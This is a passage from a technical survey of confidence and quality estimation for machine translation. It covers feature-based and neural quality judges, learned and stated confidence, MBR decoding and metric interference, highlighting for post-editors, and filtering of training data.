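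The nearly even split may be partly an artefact. In all 18 combinations of model and task, the change for token entropy was almost exactly the opposite of the change for token probability. This suggests that the calculation treated high entropy as high confidence, in which case some of the reported losses were really gains. The average log probability per token does not have this problem. For translation, its ranking improved by 0.09 to 0.34 in five of the six models and worsened by 0.10 in the nine-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2. The smallest gains were within the variation between training runs.

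Before fine-tuning, the models mostly continued the text instead of doing the task, so their scores from that stage are a doubtful baseline. Between the first round of training and the last, only two of the 216 combinations became significantly worse.

They also followed individual outputs from the first round to the last. In translation, the probability rose while the quality fell more often than the reverse in four of the six models. In Qwen 2.5, for example, this happened for 30% of the test sentences and the reverse for 14%. In Llama 3.1 the reverse was more common, at 29% against 16%, and in Flan-T5 it accounted for 80%. Scores based on agreement between translations produced with dropout more often fell while the quality rose. The researchers suggest that fine-tuning raises the probability of outputs that resemble the training examples, whether or not they are correct. They found small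 correlations of this kind in question answering and mathematics.

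## A separate model that judges the translation

Token probabilities, word posteriors and dropout scores all come from the translation system. Another approach leaves that system unchanged and trains a second model to predict whether its output is correct, using translations whose quality is already known. The second model can use any evidence about the source and the translation, so the system's own probability is only one of many possible inputs, and some designs omit it. Gandrabur and Foster's networks did this for suggestions of up to four words, and a 2003 workshop at Johns Hopkins University applied the idea to whole sentences.

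### The Johns Hopkins workshop

Blatz and colleagues worked with Chinese-to-English translations from that year's evaluation by NIST, the US standards institute, and predicted correctness for both sentences and words. Quirk puts the source text at about 5,000 sentences, with N-best lists of 101 to 16,384 hypotheses each. That makes between 500,000 and 80 million training examples, far too many for people to grade, so the team scored each translation against references with either a version of the word error rate or the NIST score, a variant of BLEU that gives rarer word sequences more weight. Specia, Cancedda and colleagues (2009) report in *Estimating the Sentence-Level Quality of Machine Translation Systems* that the team then counted the best 5% or 30% as correct.

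For the sentence task, the team computed 91 features of each translation. The table gives examples from Felice's summary in *Linguistic Indicators for Quality Estimation of Machine Translations* (2012).

| What the features describe | Examples |
|---|---|
| Source sentence | Length, language model probability, how common its word sequences are in a large corpus |
| Translation | Language model probability, unmatched brackets and quotation marks, words with closely related meanings |
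| Both together | Ratio of lengths, IBM model 1 probability in each direction, distance between aligned words |
| The system's search | Scores of the separate models, amount of pruning |
| Other hypotheses | Rank in the N-best list, edit distance to the most central hypothesis, how consistently the list translates each source word |

Felice also reports that the team distinguished weak from strong confidence estimation. A weak estimate is any score that can later be mapped to a quality scale or a probability, while a strong one directly estimates the probability that the translation is correct. This resembles the distinction between discrimination and calibration.

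The team tried two main kinds of learner. Naive Bayes treats every feature as independent evidence and multiplies the results. For features x₁, x₂ and so on, and correctness C, the odds that a translation is correct are

P(C = 1 | x) / P(C = 0 | x) = P(C = 1) / P(C = 0) × ∏ᵢ [ p(xᵢ | C = 1) / p(xᵢ | C = 0) ]

Suppose half of all translations are correct, and short source sentences are three times as common among the correct ones as among the incorrect ones. A short source then gives odds of 3 to 1, or a confidence of 0.75. If the features also include the length of the translation, naive Bayes multiplies the odds by 3 again. The odds become 9 to 1 and the confidence 0.90, even though translation length adds almost no information beyond source length. A multilayer perceptron, a small neural network with at least one hidden layer, learns all its weights together and can discount such duplicate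 features.

According to Felice, the perceptrons did better than naive Bayes, and whole sentences were harder to judge than words. The models were poor at separating good sentence translations from bad ones, apparently because the automatic labels were only moderately related to human judgment.

Later accounts differ on which sentence features worked best. Specia and colleagues write that the team tested each feature alone and also removed features one at a time, and found none significantly more relevant than the others. Felice writes that features of the translation and the N-best list did better than the rest. Both accounts can be true, because removing one feature from 91 changes little if others contain the same information. A group of features can therefore matter even though no single one does. Results on the word task were clearer, with word posterior probabilities combined with IBM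 model 1 outperforming all the other single features, including those based on meaning.

Raybaud and colleagues later measured how much combining features helps. They used the equal error rate, the error rate at the threshold where the share of wrong items accepted equals the share of correct items rejected. Random scores have a rate of 50%. For words, the best single feature had a rate of 36.3% and the combination 35.0%. For sentences, the combination lowered the rate from 34.2% to 29.0%. Combining features may help more with sentences because they can fail in more ways, through omissions, bad grammar or unrelated content, and each affects different features.

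### From the system's confidence to the quality of the text

In 2009, Specia and colleagues changed the task from sorting translations into good and bad to predicting a continuous score. The boundary between good and bad is hard to draw, and an editor can't tell from a yes-or-no answer how long a sentence will take to correct. They also divided their 84 features into 54 "glass-box" features, which require access to the translation system, and 30 "black-box" features, which anyone can compute from the source, the translation and ordinary text collections.

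Many of the features overlap. The set included the score of each model inside the SMT system, for example, and also the sum of those scores. Ordinary regression becomes unstable with such inputs, since it can give one feature a large positive weight and its near-copy a large negative one. The researchers therefore used partial least squares, which first compresses the features into a few combined variables and predicts the score from those. They ranked the features by weight and kept only as many as improved predictions on separate data. They measured the error as the root mean square of the difference between the true score y and the prediction ŷ:

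error = √[ (1/N) Σⱼ (yⱼ − ŷⱼ)² ]

| Score to predict | Translations | Error, selected features | Error, all features |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST score, from 0 to 18.44 | French–English, one SMT system | 1.50 | 1.67 |
| Human adequacy grade, from 1 to 5 | Several language pairs, four systems | 1.06 to 1.16 | 1.17 to 1.20 |
| Human grade of editing needed, from 1 to 4 | English–Spanish, four SMT systems | 0.60 to 0.72 | 0.75 to 1.55 |
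| Editing time, seconds per source word | English–Russian, three systems | 1.95 to 3.88 | 2.08 to 4.89 |

Using fewer features reduced the error on every dataset. On the French–English data, three of the most consistently useful features were the average number of possible translations per source word, the ratio of the source and target sentence lengths, and the share of search paths that the system abandoned. The SMT system's own overall score was not among the most useful features.

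The researchers compared the two kinds of feature directly on one English–Spanish system translating parliamentary text. The error was 0.690 with glass-box features and 0.706 without them, a difference smaller than the variation between random splits of the data. Individually, glass-box features were more informative. The best had a correlation of about 0.5 with the human grades, against about 0.4 for the best black-box feature. But the black-box features, which are simple facts about the text, made up for nearly all of that advantage when combined. The result may not hold for other systems or other kinds of text.

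The predicted scores correlated at 0.60 with the human grades, far above METEOR (0.38) and BLEU (0.34), even though those metrics used reference translations. The comparison favours the trained model, because it had learned from grades of the same system's translations in the same subject area. If the model fits well, an error of 0.69 and a correlation of 0.60 imply that giving every sentence the average grade would have an error of about 0.86, so the model's error was about a fifth lower. The model should rarely mistake a translation fit for use (grade 4) for one that needs complete retranslation (grade 1), because a three-point miss is more than four times the typical error. Specia and colleagues conclude that this would never happen, but an average error cannot guarantee that.

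The WMT competitions that began in 2012 favoured black-box judges, because organisers can easily give every team the same sentences, translations and human scores, but usually don't provide the system that produced the translations. Methods that need the system were therefore hard to test. Niehues and Pham (2019), in *Modeling Confidence in Sequence-to-Sequence Models*, explain that they could not use existing quality estimation datasets for this reason and had to collect their own annotations. Felice describes researchers as moving from asking how confident a system was in its output to asking how good the translation itself was.

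A judge that needs only the text can rate a commercial system, a rule-based system or a human translator, and it usually needs less computation. But it can't use evidence from inside the translation system. Suppose two systems produce the same sentence, one with almost no alternatives and the other after a close choice between "flight" and "theft". The translations are equally good, so a perfect judge should give them the same score. But a judge that misses an error in the sentence could have used the close choice as a warning.

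Early judging models were also limited because many of their features described the source sentence. Its length and rare words help predict how hard it will be to translate, but they are the same for every translation of it. A model that relies on these features can help an editor find sentences to check but still be poor at choosing between two systems.

Felice tried to recover some of the lost information by adding linguistic features, such as whether subjects and verbs agree and how many words a spell checker accepts. Every combination of linguistic and simple features had a lower average error than the simple baseline, but linguistic features alone did no better than simple ones. Felice also describes work by Albrecht and Hwa, who compared a translation with the output of other systems, called pseudo-references, and trained a regression model on the similarities. The model's scores agreed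 with human judgments better than BLEU and METEOR scores computed from human references. Like the word posterior, this method measures agreement, but between systems instead of between one system's hypotheses. It fails when the systems share an error, which is likely if they learned from the same texts.

### Neural judges

Neural networks removed the need to design features by hand. In the predictor–estimator design, which the OpenKiwi toolkit includes, training has two stages. The predictor first learns from ordinary parallel text to predict each word of a translation from the source sentence and the words on either side. This needs no quality labels, so it can use millions of sentences. The estimator then learns to turn the predictor's internal states into quality scores, using a much smaller set of labelled translations. Unlike the translation system, the predictor uses the words that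 follow. It might assign "theft" a low probability because the next words are "was delayed by fog", which the translation system had not yet generated when it chose "theft".

Pretrained encoders later took over the predictor's role. These are networks that have learned to represent text in many languages, typically by filling in missing words. Rei, Treviso and colleagues (2022), in *CometKiwi*, combined the predictor–estimator design with COMET, a framework for training metrics on human judgments. The encoder reads the source and the translation and produces a vector for each token. One output layer turns these vectors into a score for the sentence, and another tags each token as correct or incorrect. A typical loss for training both together is

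L = λ₁ (q − q̂)² − λ₂ (1/T) Σₜ log p(cₜ)

where q is the human score, q̂ the predicted score, T the number of tokens, and p(cₜ) the probability that the tagger gives to the right tag for token t. The constants λ₁ and λ₂ set the balance between the two tasks. Rei and colleagues report that joint training improved the results. Showing the model reference translations during an earlier stage of training also helped for several language pairs, even though the finished model does not use references.

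*Scaling up COMETKIWI* (Rei, Guerreiro and colleagues, 2023) presents a larger version of the model. It ranked first among multilingual entries in every task of the 2023 WMT competition, which covered sentence scores, word tags and error spans. Its correlation with human judgments was up to 0.10 higher than the 2022 model's and up to 0.038 higher than the next-best multilingual entry's. These are rank correlations, so they measure discrimination and not calibration.

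A translation model's own probability can understate the quality of a translation, because the model has to divide its probability between "begin" and "start" when both are right. A neural judge trained on good grades for both can give each a high score. In tests by Dinh and Niehues on Tower's translations from English into nine languages, scores from the 2022 CometKiwi model correlated at 0.50 to 0.63 with quality scores from XCOMET, compared with only 0.15 to 0.18 for the probabilities of Tower's complete translations. The gap exaggerates the judge's advantage, since the probabilities were not corrected for length and XCOMET is related to CometKiwi.

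Judging models also miss some kinds of error. In the hallucination tests by Guerreiro and colleagues, CometKiwi was worse than log probability at detecting translations fully detached from the source. Such translations are rare in ordinary output, so the graded translations used to train a judging model may include few examples.

A large language model can judge a translation without being trained on quality scores. A user gives it the source and the translation and asks for a score or a list of errors. This avoids having to collect scores for training, but the result depends on the prompt and on how well the model handles both languages. The judge can also be the model that produced the translation. Dinh and Niehues used this self-judging as a baseline, and their sigmoid head predicted translation quality better overall.

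Researchers have also begun to use language models to label the outputs on which they test confidence scores. For question answering and part of the paraphrasing tests, Dinh and Niehues asked a 72-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 whether each output was correct, and treated its answers as the truth. This makes large tests practical, but where the labeling model is wrong, a confidence score that matches its mistakes rates better than one that is correct.

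### Confidence learned inside the translator

A confidence estimator can also be trained along with the translation system. Lu, Zeng and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Confidence for Transformer-Based Neural Machine Translation*, let the system ask for hints during training and measured how often it needed them. At each step, a small extra network reads the translator's internal state and produces a confidence c between 0 and 1. The training program then mixes the right answer into the prediction. If the system gave the reference token a probability p, its probability after the hint is c·p + (1 − c). A low c brings a large hint and makes the prediction look better, so the loss includes a charge for it:

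L = −log(c·p + 1 − c) − λ log c

For a fixed p, the loss is lowest when c = λ / [(1 + λ)(1 − p)], or when c = 1 if that value exceeds 1. With λ = 0.5, a reference token with a probability of 0.1 gives a confidence of 0.37, and one with a probability of 0.5 gives 0.67. If the token's probability is above two thirds, the loss is lowest without hints. The extra network does not see the reference, so it has to learn from the system's internal state which situations usually require help. When the system translates new text, it gets no hints, and c serves as the confidence score.

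This method needs no human grades. Lu and colleagues report that it did well at estimating the quality of words and sentences, and that it helped to identify faulty training examples and text from unfamiliar subject areas. But the hint always points to the one word in the reference. If "begin" and "start" are equally common, the best probability for each is still 0.5, and with a λ of 0.5 the confidence settles at 0.67, although both words are correct. The confidence is closer to the truth than the probability, but having to choose between synonyms still lowers it.

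### Familiarity with the training data

A system should translate a sentence better if it has learned from similar ones. Quirk's 2004 judging model measured this similarity by tiling. It covered the sentence with as few word sequences, or tiles, from the training text as possible, and gave each unknown word its own tile. Suppose the longest parts of "click the button to restart the printer" that occur in the training text are "click the button to" and "restart the printer". Two tiles cover the seven words, so the average tile size is 3.5 words. If "the printer" is the only part of "the duchess kicked the printer" longer than one word that occurs in the training text, the five words need four tiles, and the average is 1.25.

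Quirk gave the judge the average tile size for the source and for the translation, along with the difference and ratio between the two. The translation system was trained on 351,026 Spanish–English sentence pairs, mostly from product manuals and technical support, so short tiles indicated that a sentence was unlike those texts. Quirk did not measure how much tiling contributed to the judge's accuracy. Specia and colleagues found related evidence in their French–English data, where the useful features included how often the source sentence's word sequences appeared in a large corpus.

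Tiling compares only the words themselves, so it treats a synonym as no more familiar than an unrelated word. Niehues and Pham compared a neural system's internal states instead. The system's encoder produces a vector for each source token that also reflects its context. Niehues and Pham stored these vectors for the whole training set, and measured how far each token of a new sentence was from its nearest neighbour:

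sᵢ = minₖ ‖hᵢ − hₖ‖

Here hᵢ is the vector of token i in the new sentence, and k runs over all the tokens in the training data. The least familiar token determines the confidence in the sentence.

Storing every vector is impractical for large training sets. Niehues and Pham instead trained an autoencoder, a small network that compresses each vector and then reconstructs it. The network learns to reconstruct typical vectors well, so a large reconstruction error indicates an unusual one.

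The researchers tested these signals on a German–English system trained on TED talks. Annotators marked mistranslated source words in 1,177 sentences and found at least one in 40% of them. The researchers then counted how many of these faulty sentences had the lowest confidence under each signal. The 10% of sentences with the lowest token probability contained 17.7% of the faulty ones, so about 70% of the sentences in that group were faulty. Among the 20% of sentences furthest from the training data, about 65% were faulty, and with the autoencoder the share was about 59%. Familiarity was therefore clearly informative, but less so than the system's own probability.

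Familiarity is an imperfect measure of quality. A word like *vol* may occur thousands of times in the training data and still be ambiguous, while a new surname makes a sentence unfamiliar but is easy to copy. Niehues and Pham therefore also combined familiarity with the translator's word probabilities. They replaced the translator's internal state with the autoencoder's reconstruction of it and recomputed the probability of the chosen word. If the state is typical, the reconstruction is accurate and the probability hardly changes. If the state is unusual, the reconstruction loses information the translator relied on, and the probability tends to fall. They report that their methods improved confidence estimates for sentences and for individual source words.

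Someone who can't read the translation can use confidence scores for the source words to rephrase the parts that are difficult for the system. Familiarity gives these scores directly. Confidence in translated words first has to be mapped back to the source, so Niehues and Pham trained another small network to predict the translator's state for a target word from the encoder's state for a source word. They paired the words whose predicted and actual states matched best, which worked much better than using a standard alignment program.

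A trained judge can encounter text unlike its training data even when the translator has been trained on similar text. Specia and colleagues noted in 2009 that their method needed graded examples for each language pair and subject area. On their data with several language pairs, an indicator of whether the text came from the system's usual subject area was among the most useful features. Pretrained encoders have reduced the judge's dependence on matching training data but have not removed it. In Dinh and Niehues's tests of the sigmoid head, CometKiwi generally led on texts from the WMT competitions, which resembled its training data, but fell behind on biomedical texts.

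The language pairs also differed between the two tests, so the subject may not be the only cause. Still, a hospital or drug company might see the same reversal, so it would need to test a judge on some of its own graded translations before trusting that judge's ranking from a public competition.

### Models that state their own confidence

A user can also ask a language model directly how sure it is of a translation. Marashian and colleagues did this with prompts that did not identify the translation as the model's own. Their method is therefore close to using a language model as a judge, except that the same model translates and judges. It works without access to the model's probabilities, which many commercial services withhold. The model can also rate "begin" and "start" separately, so a high rating for one need not lower the rating for the other.

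The researchers tested Aya23 and Llama 3 on translations from English into Chinese, Czech, Hindi, Japanese and Russian. They had 634 translations with marked errors for each model and language, and used 100 to choose a threshold and 534 for the test. In the table, the first number in each pair is for Aya23 and the second for Llama 3. The last column gives the rank correlation between the stated confidence and the token probability.

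| Signal | F1 on wrong tokens | ECE | Correlation with probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random labels | 0.04 / 0.06 | – | – |
| Token probability | 0.12 / 0.12 | 0.15 / 0.10 | – |
| Token entropy | 0.13 / 0.13 | 0.06 / 0.05 | – |
| List of doubtful passages | 0.12 / 0.14 | 0.31 / 0.33 | 0.04 / 0.11 |
| Number for each word | 0.13 / 0.16 | 0.26 / 0.24 | 0.13 / 0.16 |
| Six-step scale for each word | 0.10 / 0.17 | 0.12 / 0.09 | 0.05 / 0.12 |
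| Number for each token | 0.12 / 0.14 | 0.48 / 0.23 | −0.07 / 0.08 |
| Six-step scale for each token | 0.12 / 0.11 | 0.25 / 0.09 | −0.03 / −0.04 |

In five of the ten combinations of model and language, stated confidence did better than both probability and entropy, and neither internal signal significantly outperformed all five prompts in any combination. This count favours stated confidence, however, because the comparison included five prompts but only two internal signals. The largest difference was for Llama 3's Japanese translations, where the best prompt had an F1 of 0.13 and both internal signals had 0.04. The researchers developed the prompts on Aya23's Czech translations, so fitting the prompts to one model does not explain why they worked better for Llama 3.

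The low correlations between stated confidence and probability don't show that combining the two would work much better, because two weak signals have a low correlation even when they measure the same thing. If each has a correlation of 0.2 with the truth and the rest is independent noise, their correlation with each other is only 0.04. Settling the question would require testing the combination directly.

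The numeric ratings were less precise than they seem. Both models gave only multiples of 0.1, and about 97% of Aya23's word ratings were multiples of 0.2, which is no finer than the six-step verbal scale. The verbal scale was better calibrated, but its ECE depends on the values from 0 to 1 that the researchers assigned to the six steps.

The prompts also differed in the kinds of word they flagged. When the models rated whole words, they flagged unusually many punctuation marks and too few nouns and names. The list and the token ratings matched the real distribution of errors more closely. All the methods, including the internal ones, were better at finding errors in content words such as nouns, verbs and adjectives than in function words. The list needs one extra request per translation, whereas rating words individually takes a separate request for every word. Token probabilities need no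 extra requests.

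## What confidence scores have been used for, and whether they helped

The early papers proposed using confidence scores to choose among candidate translations, to show translators where the errors might be, and to decide which output a person should check. Later researchers also used them to select training data. Scores that rank translations correctly are enough to pick the best of several, but a program that lets some translations through unchecked also needs an estimate of how likely each one is to be wrong.

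### Choosing among a statistical system's candidates

Ueffing and Ney used confidence to rescore N-best lists of up to 15,000 hypotheses for Parliament speeches translated from Spanish. For each hypothesis, they multiplied the phrase-based confidence values of its words to get a sentence score. They also recorded the lowest value, since one very doubtful word can spoil a sentence. They added both numbers to the system's own score and tuned all the weights for BLEU on a development set. The table gives BLEU scores on the test set.

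| Starting point | Letter case | Without confidence | With confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| System alone | ignored | 45.5 | 46.5 |
| System with three other rescoring models | ignored | 46.6 | 47.2 |
| System alone | counted | 45.1 | 45.6 |
| System with three other rescoring models | counted | 45.9 | 46.2 |

When case was ignored, adding confidence alone gained almost as much as adding the three other models together (1.0 points against 1.1). The system with those three models had already come first in a 2005 evaluation of European research systems, so even a further 0.3 points was a respectable result. But all the evidence comes from automatic measures, and not all of them showed an improvement. When case was counted, adding confidence to the plain system raised the word error rate from 42.5% to 42.7%.

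The phrase-based measure helped with rescoring, although it had been worse than the posteriors or IBM model 1 at finding wrong words in the speeches. Finding wrong words means comparing words from different sentences, while rescoring only compares hypotheses for the same sentence.

Bach and colleagues chose among an Arabic–English system's hypotheses by confidence alone. They scored each hypothesis by the average probability that its words were good, as estimated by a classifier trained on human corrections. Choosing from the top 20 hypotheses lowered the translation error rate from 50.2 to 49.3, but BLEU rose only from 30.6 to 30.7. With 40 or more hypotheses, BLEU fell slightly below 30.6.

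Quirk used confidence scores to choose between two translation systems. If the estimated confidence in MSR-MT's translation was above a cut-off, the program kept it; otherwise it used Systran's. Quirk set the cut-off on 50 sentences and tested it on another 100, which six people had graded from 1 to 4.

| Method | Average human grade |
|---|---|
| Systran alone | 2.11 |
| Random choice | 2.31 |
| MSR-MT alone | 2.51 |
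| Choice by confidence | 2.55 |
| Best possible choice | 2.65 |

The gain of 0.04 is a little over a quarter of what perfect choices would have gained. Over 100 sentences, it totals four grade points, which two or three lucky choices could produce. The program also had no confidence estimate for Systran, so it could not detect when Systran's translation was even worse.

None of these methods requires calibrated scores, because Ueffing and Ney's tuned weights and Quirk's cut-off both correct for the scale. Calibration matters when a program compares confidence scores from different systems, as Gandrabur and Foster's did.

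### Minimum Bayes risk decoding and learned quality scores

Choosing among candidates is now routine. Chen, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Quit While You're Ahead*, report that nearly all the leading systems in recent WMT competitions did it, either while translating or while preparing training data. There are two main methods. Quality estimation (QE) reranking scores each candidate against the source with a learned judge such as CometKiwi and takes the highest. Minimum Bayes risk (MBR) decoding, which comes from SMT, takes the candidate most similar to the others:

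score(h) = (1/M) Σₘ u(h, hₘ)

Here h₁ to h_M are translations sampled from the system, and u measures how similar the candidate h is to each of them.

Suppose a system samples the four earlier translations of *Wir können das machen* once each, and u is the share of words that two translations have in common in the same order. "We can do that" shares all its words with itself and three out of four with each of the others, so it scores 0.81. The other three candidates each score 0.69. With this choice of u, a candidate's score is the average of its word posteriors under the alignment rule. MBR decoding is therefore closely related to the early confidence measures, and it too fails when most samples share an error.

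Modern systems usually replace word overlap with a learned metric such as COMET, which scores paraphrases as similar. A translation with "begin" can then raise the score of one with "start", whereas the older posteriors split the probability between the two words.

Chen and colleagues compared MBR decoding, using COMET, with QE reranking, using CometKiwi. They tested both on the 2024 and 2025 WMT test sets, with three language models and 512 candidates per source segment. The evaluation metrics included GEMBA, which uses a separate language model to find errors. MBR decoding scored better on GEMBA in five of the six combinations of model and test set, though most of the differences were small. It also scored better in all six on a measure of overlap with the reference. The experiment did not include a system without reranking, so it does not show how much either method improved the translations.

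Generating 512 candidates took an average of 53.5 seconds per segment, and the MBR comparisons took another 1.4 seconds. To reduce this time, Chen and colleagues generated eight candidates at a time until the best score stopped changing. Their recommended setting made MBR decoding 1.5 to 2.7 times faster and QE reranking 3.4 to 4.1 times faster, with little change in most quality scores.

Models trained to score translations may no longer be good enough to choose between strong ones. In *UvA-MT's Participation in the WMT26 General Translation Shared Task*, Wu, Troshin and colleagues (2026) took about 200 English texts for each of two target languages and sampled eight translations of each text from the systems in the 2025 competition. They compared the scoring models' rankings with human grades. They also had language models compare the translations in pairs, showing each pair in both orders,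 and ranked the translations by wins minus losses.

| Judge | Rank correlation, Chinese / Russian | Best translation chosen, Chinese / Russian | Verdicts that changed with the order, Chinese / Russian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 0 / 0 | 12.5% / 12.5% | – |
| CometKiwi (2023, XL) | 0.02 / 0.05 | 15.7% / 16.0% | 0% / 0% |
| MetricX-24 (XXL) | 0.02 / 0.06 | 18.2% / 17.5% | 0% / 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, in pairs | 0.10 / 0.16 | 20.7% / 32.5% | 51% / 48% |
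| Gemini 3.5 Flash, in pairs | 0.22 / 0.31 | 20.2% / 36.0% | 14% / 10% |

The learned judges were close to chance, and the newer language model was clearly better at ranking. For Chinese, however, it found the best translation only slightly more often than MetricX did. Wu and colleagues argue that comparing pairs reduces the need for calibration, because the judge only has to choose the better translation. The experiment cannot separate the benefit of comparing pairs from the strength of the language models, since none of the language models graded translations one at a time.

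### When a system's output depends on the score

Choosing the candidate with the highest score also favours candidates whose scores are too high. Suppose all the candidates are equally good, and the errors in their scores are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 3 points. On average, the top score among eight candidates will be about 4 points too high, and the top score among 512 will be about 9 points too high.

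In *Adding Chocolate to MINT*, Pombal, Guerreiro and colleagues (2025) use the term "metric interference" for the general problem of evaluating a translation with the same metric that was used to produce it, or with a related one. They translated English into Chinese with the language model Tower, once by taking the most probable token at each step and once by MBR decoding over 20 candidates.

| How the system chose its output | COMET | BLEURT | chrF | BLEU |
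|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most probable token at each step | 87.22 | 72.89 | 43.23 | 44.46 |
| MBR decoding with COMET | 88.38 | 72.55 | 39.75 | 40.21 |
| MBR decoding with BLEURT | 87.06 | 74.33 | 38.91 | 39.14 |

COMET and BLEURT are learned metrics, while chrF and BLEU count matching characters and words. Output selected with the help of a learned metric scored best on that metric, but its chrF and BLEU scores fell. The translations may not have got worse, because a good rewording also lowers BLEU. Pombal and colleagues cite earlier human evaluations that favoured MBR decoding, so part of the improvement is probably real, but the metric used for selection exaggerates it. They found the same exaggeration when they compared COMET scores with human grades.

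A common precaution is to evaluate with a different metric. *Investigating Test-Time Scaling with Reranking for Machine Translation* (2025), for example, selects translations with CometKiwi alone and evaluates them with five other metrics, plus human grades for English to Japanese. Pombal and colleagues warn that a different metric is not enough if it was trained on similar data, because it may share the first one's errors. Their correction predicts the affected metric's undistorted score from the scores of several other metrics, using systems that were not tuned on the affected metric. On the 2024 WMT data, the correction ranked translations more accurately than leading metrics for most language pairs.

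The experiments by Chen and colleagues also show signs of the problem. With the language model Hy-MT2 on the 2024 test set, searching all 512 candidates instead of stopping very early raised the average CometKiwi score from 0.829 to 0.837. But the GEMBA score worsened from −2.03 to −2.37 (zero is best), and overlap with the reference also fell. Across the six combinations of model and test set, GEMBA scores were better with the shorter search in three and with the full search in three, so searching more candidates is not always harmful. The drop in BLEU that Bach and colleagues saw with longer lists may have a similar cause.

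*Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (2025) cautioned that its automatic ranking might favour systems that use reranking. Shy-hunyuan-MT came first in that ranking for all but one language pair, but *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) reports that human judges placed it considerably lower. This fits the warning, although automatic scores can be biased for other reasons too.

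### Marking doubtful words for translators

Bach and colleagues designed a display that showed a word in large red type if its estimated probability of being correct was 0.45 or less, in small black type if it was at least 0.8, and in medium orange type if it was in between. They planned to study whether this made editors faster, but the paper reports no such test.

The QE4PE study by Sarti and colleagues tested the idea with professionals. In the main task, 24 editors corrected translations of biomedical abstracts and social media posts, made by the NLLB network. For each target language, Italian and Dutch, three editors worked without highlights and three with each of these kinds:

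- XCOMET, the trained judge, marked error spans.
- An uncertainty method marked words whose log probability varied most over ten passes with dropout.
- "Oracle" highlights marked text that at least two of three other professionals had changed, as an example of nearly ideal error detection.

The researchers first measured each editor's speed in a trial task, then divided fast and slow editors evenly among the groups. They also planted 13 serious errors, such as reversed numbers and added negations.

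No kind of highlight made editors consistently faster, and speed depended far more on the individual editor and the text. With highlights, two thirds of editors were slower on biomedical texts than they had been without them, by up to a factor of two, and two thirds were faster on social media posts, by up to a factor of three. Sarti and colleagues suggest that editors take time to check the terminology when a medical term is highlighted, but can quickly fix a clumsy phrase in a post. Editors always worked without highlights last, and on different texts, so practice and content may also have affected the comparison.

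Highlights also changed what people edited. Italian editors changed 5% of the text without highlights and 12% to 16% with them, while Dutch editors changed 14% without them and 9% to 11% with them. To measure the highlights' accuracy without this influence, the researchers compared them with the changes made by editors who had seen no highlights.

| Highlights | Share of text marked, Italian / Dutch | Precision, Italian / Dutch | Recall, Italian / Dutch |
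|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 16% / 17% | 0.06 / 0.16 | 0.18 / 0.19 |
| Dropout uncertainty | 16% / 20% | 0.11 / 0.22 | 0.37 / 0.31 |
| XCOMET | 12% / 12% | 0.14 / 0.28 | 0.35 / 0.24 |
| Oracle | 15% / 20% | 0.18 / 0.28 | 0.55 / 0.40 |

Even the oracle highlights had low precision because editors disagree so much. An editor who saw them would often have found nothing to change.

Editing improved the translations in every group, and the overall human grades did not differ notably between groups. But editors with highlights corrected 16% to 20% more of the planted errors than editors without highlights, and the dropout method had marked all 13 in both languages. The size of this benefit is uncertain because there were so few planted errors and only three editors per group.

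Most editors did not find the highlights useful, and some called them "more of an eye distraction". Most also said the highlights had not influenced their editing, although the Italian figures suggest otherwise. An earlier study of English–German editing attributed the lack of a productivity gain to inaccurate error detection. The weak response to the oracle highlights suggests that better detection alone would not make editors more productive.

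If a program highlights a fixed share of the text, its confidence scores only need to separate good translations from bad ones well. Fixed cut-offs such as 0.8 and 0.45 require calibrated scores. Otherwise, a new translation system or subject could turn most of the page red or leave it almost unmarked.

### Weighting and filtering training data

Confidence scores can also help to train a translation system. Back-translation creates extra training pairs by translating real sentences in the target language back into the source language by machine. The target side of each pair is genuine, but the source side may contain errors. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Improving Back-Translation with Uncertainty-based Confidence Estimation*, gave each such pair a weight C between 0 and 1, so that its contribution to the training objective became

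C(y, x̂) · log P(y | x̂)

where y is the genuine sentence and x̂ its machine translation. Genuine pairs had a weight of 1. They also used word confidence to reduce the attention that the network gives to doubtful source words.

The table compares several confidence scores by BLEU on a Chinese–English development set. The scores are based on the mean and variance of the translation probability over 20 passes with dropout.

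| Training data and weights | BLEU |
|---|---|
| No back-translated pairs | 45.05 |
| Back-translated pairs, unweighted | 46.23 |
| Weighted by the system's own probability | 45.41 |
| Weighted by mean probability under dropout | 45.22 |
| Weighted by variance, (1 − variance)² | 46.77 |
| Weighted by both, (1 − variance/mean)² | 47.05 |

This order seems to contradict the results of Fomicheva and colleagues, who found the dropout average much better than the variance at ranking translations. The scale of the scores probably explains the difference. If a sentence has a mean probability of 0.10 and a standard deviation of 0.05, the first dropout score gives it a weight of 0.10, and the combined formula gives it 0.95. Using probabilities as weights therefore discards most of the information in long sentences, however good they are, and the BLEU scores fell most of the way back to the level without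 back-translation. Weights must be sensible in size as well as correctly ordered, which is close to requiring calibration.

The combined weights also improved results on the test sets, from 44.76 to 45.72 for Chinese to English and from 27.04 to 28.28 for English to German. A quality estimation model trained on corrected translations did about as well for German, at 28.18. Most of the gain came from word confidence, which added 0.75 points by itself on the Chinese–English development set, compared with 0.19 for sentence confidence.

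Current practice relies more on filtering, which keeps the highest-scoring pairs and drops the rest. The organisers of the 2025 WMT competition supplied CometKiwi scores with most of the training data they recommended. Pombal and colleagues tested filtering by training a small language model, Gemma 2B, on 80,000 pairs from a pool of 10 million. For English to Chinese, random pairs gave a BLEU score of 21.7, compared with 26.2 for the top pairs by CometKiwi score, 24.2 by XCOMET and 23.1 by MetricX. None of the filters used BLEU, so metric interference is unlikely to explain these gains. However, each learned metric gave its highest score to the model trained on its own selection, so it is hard to say which filter is best.

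Filtering needs only a good ranking, since the developer decides how many sentence pairs to keep. Developers can also train a system directly on preferences between translations. *Direct Quality Optimization*, a method in the *Proceedings of the Tenth Conference on Machine Translation*, takes these preferences from a quality estimation model instead of from people. Human evaluation confirmed that optimising for the model's scores improved translations.

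### Deciding when a person must check

Sarti and colleagues report that translation companies widely use quality estimation to sort machine translations. A typical rule sends every translation scoring below a threshold to a person and accepts the rest unchecked. The rule's usefulness depends on how much text the person has to check and how many errors remain in the unchecked text.

Bach and colleagues' word classifier for a statistical system was right 68% of the time when it labelled a word bad, and it found 60% of the bad words. Together with its figures for good words, this implies that about 41% of all words were bad and that it flagged about 36%. A person who checked only the flagged words would leave a quarter of the unchecked words wrong, which is too many to publish the text.

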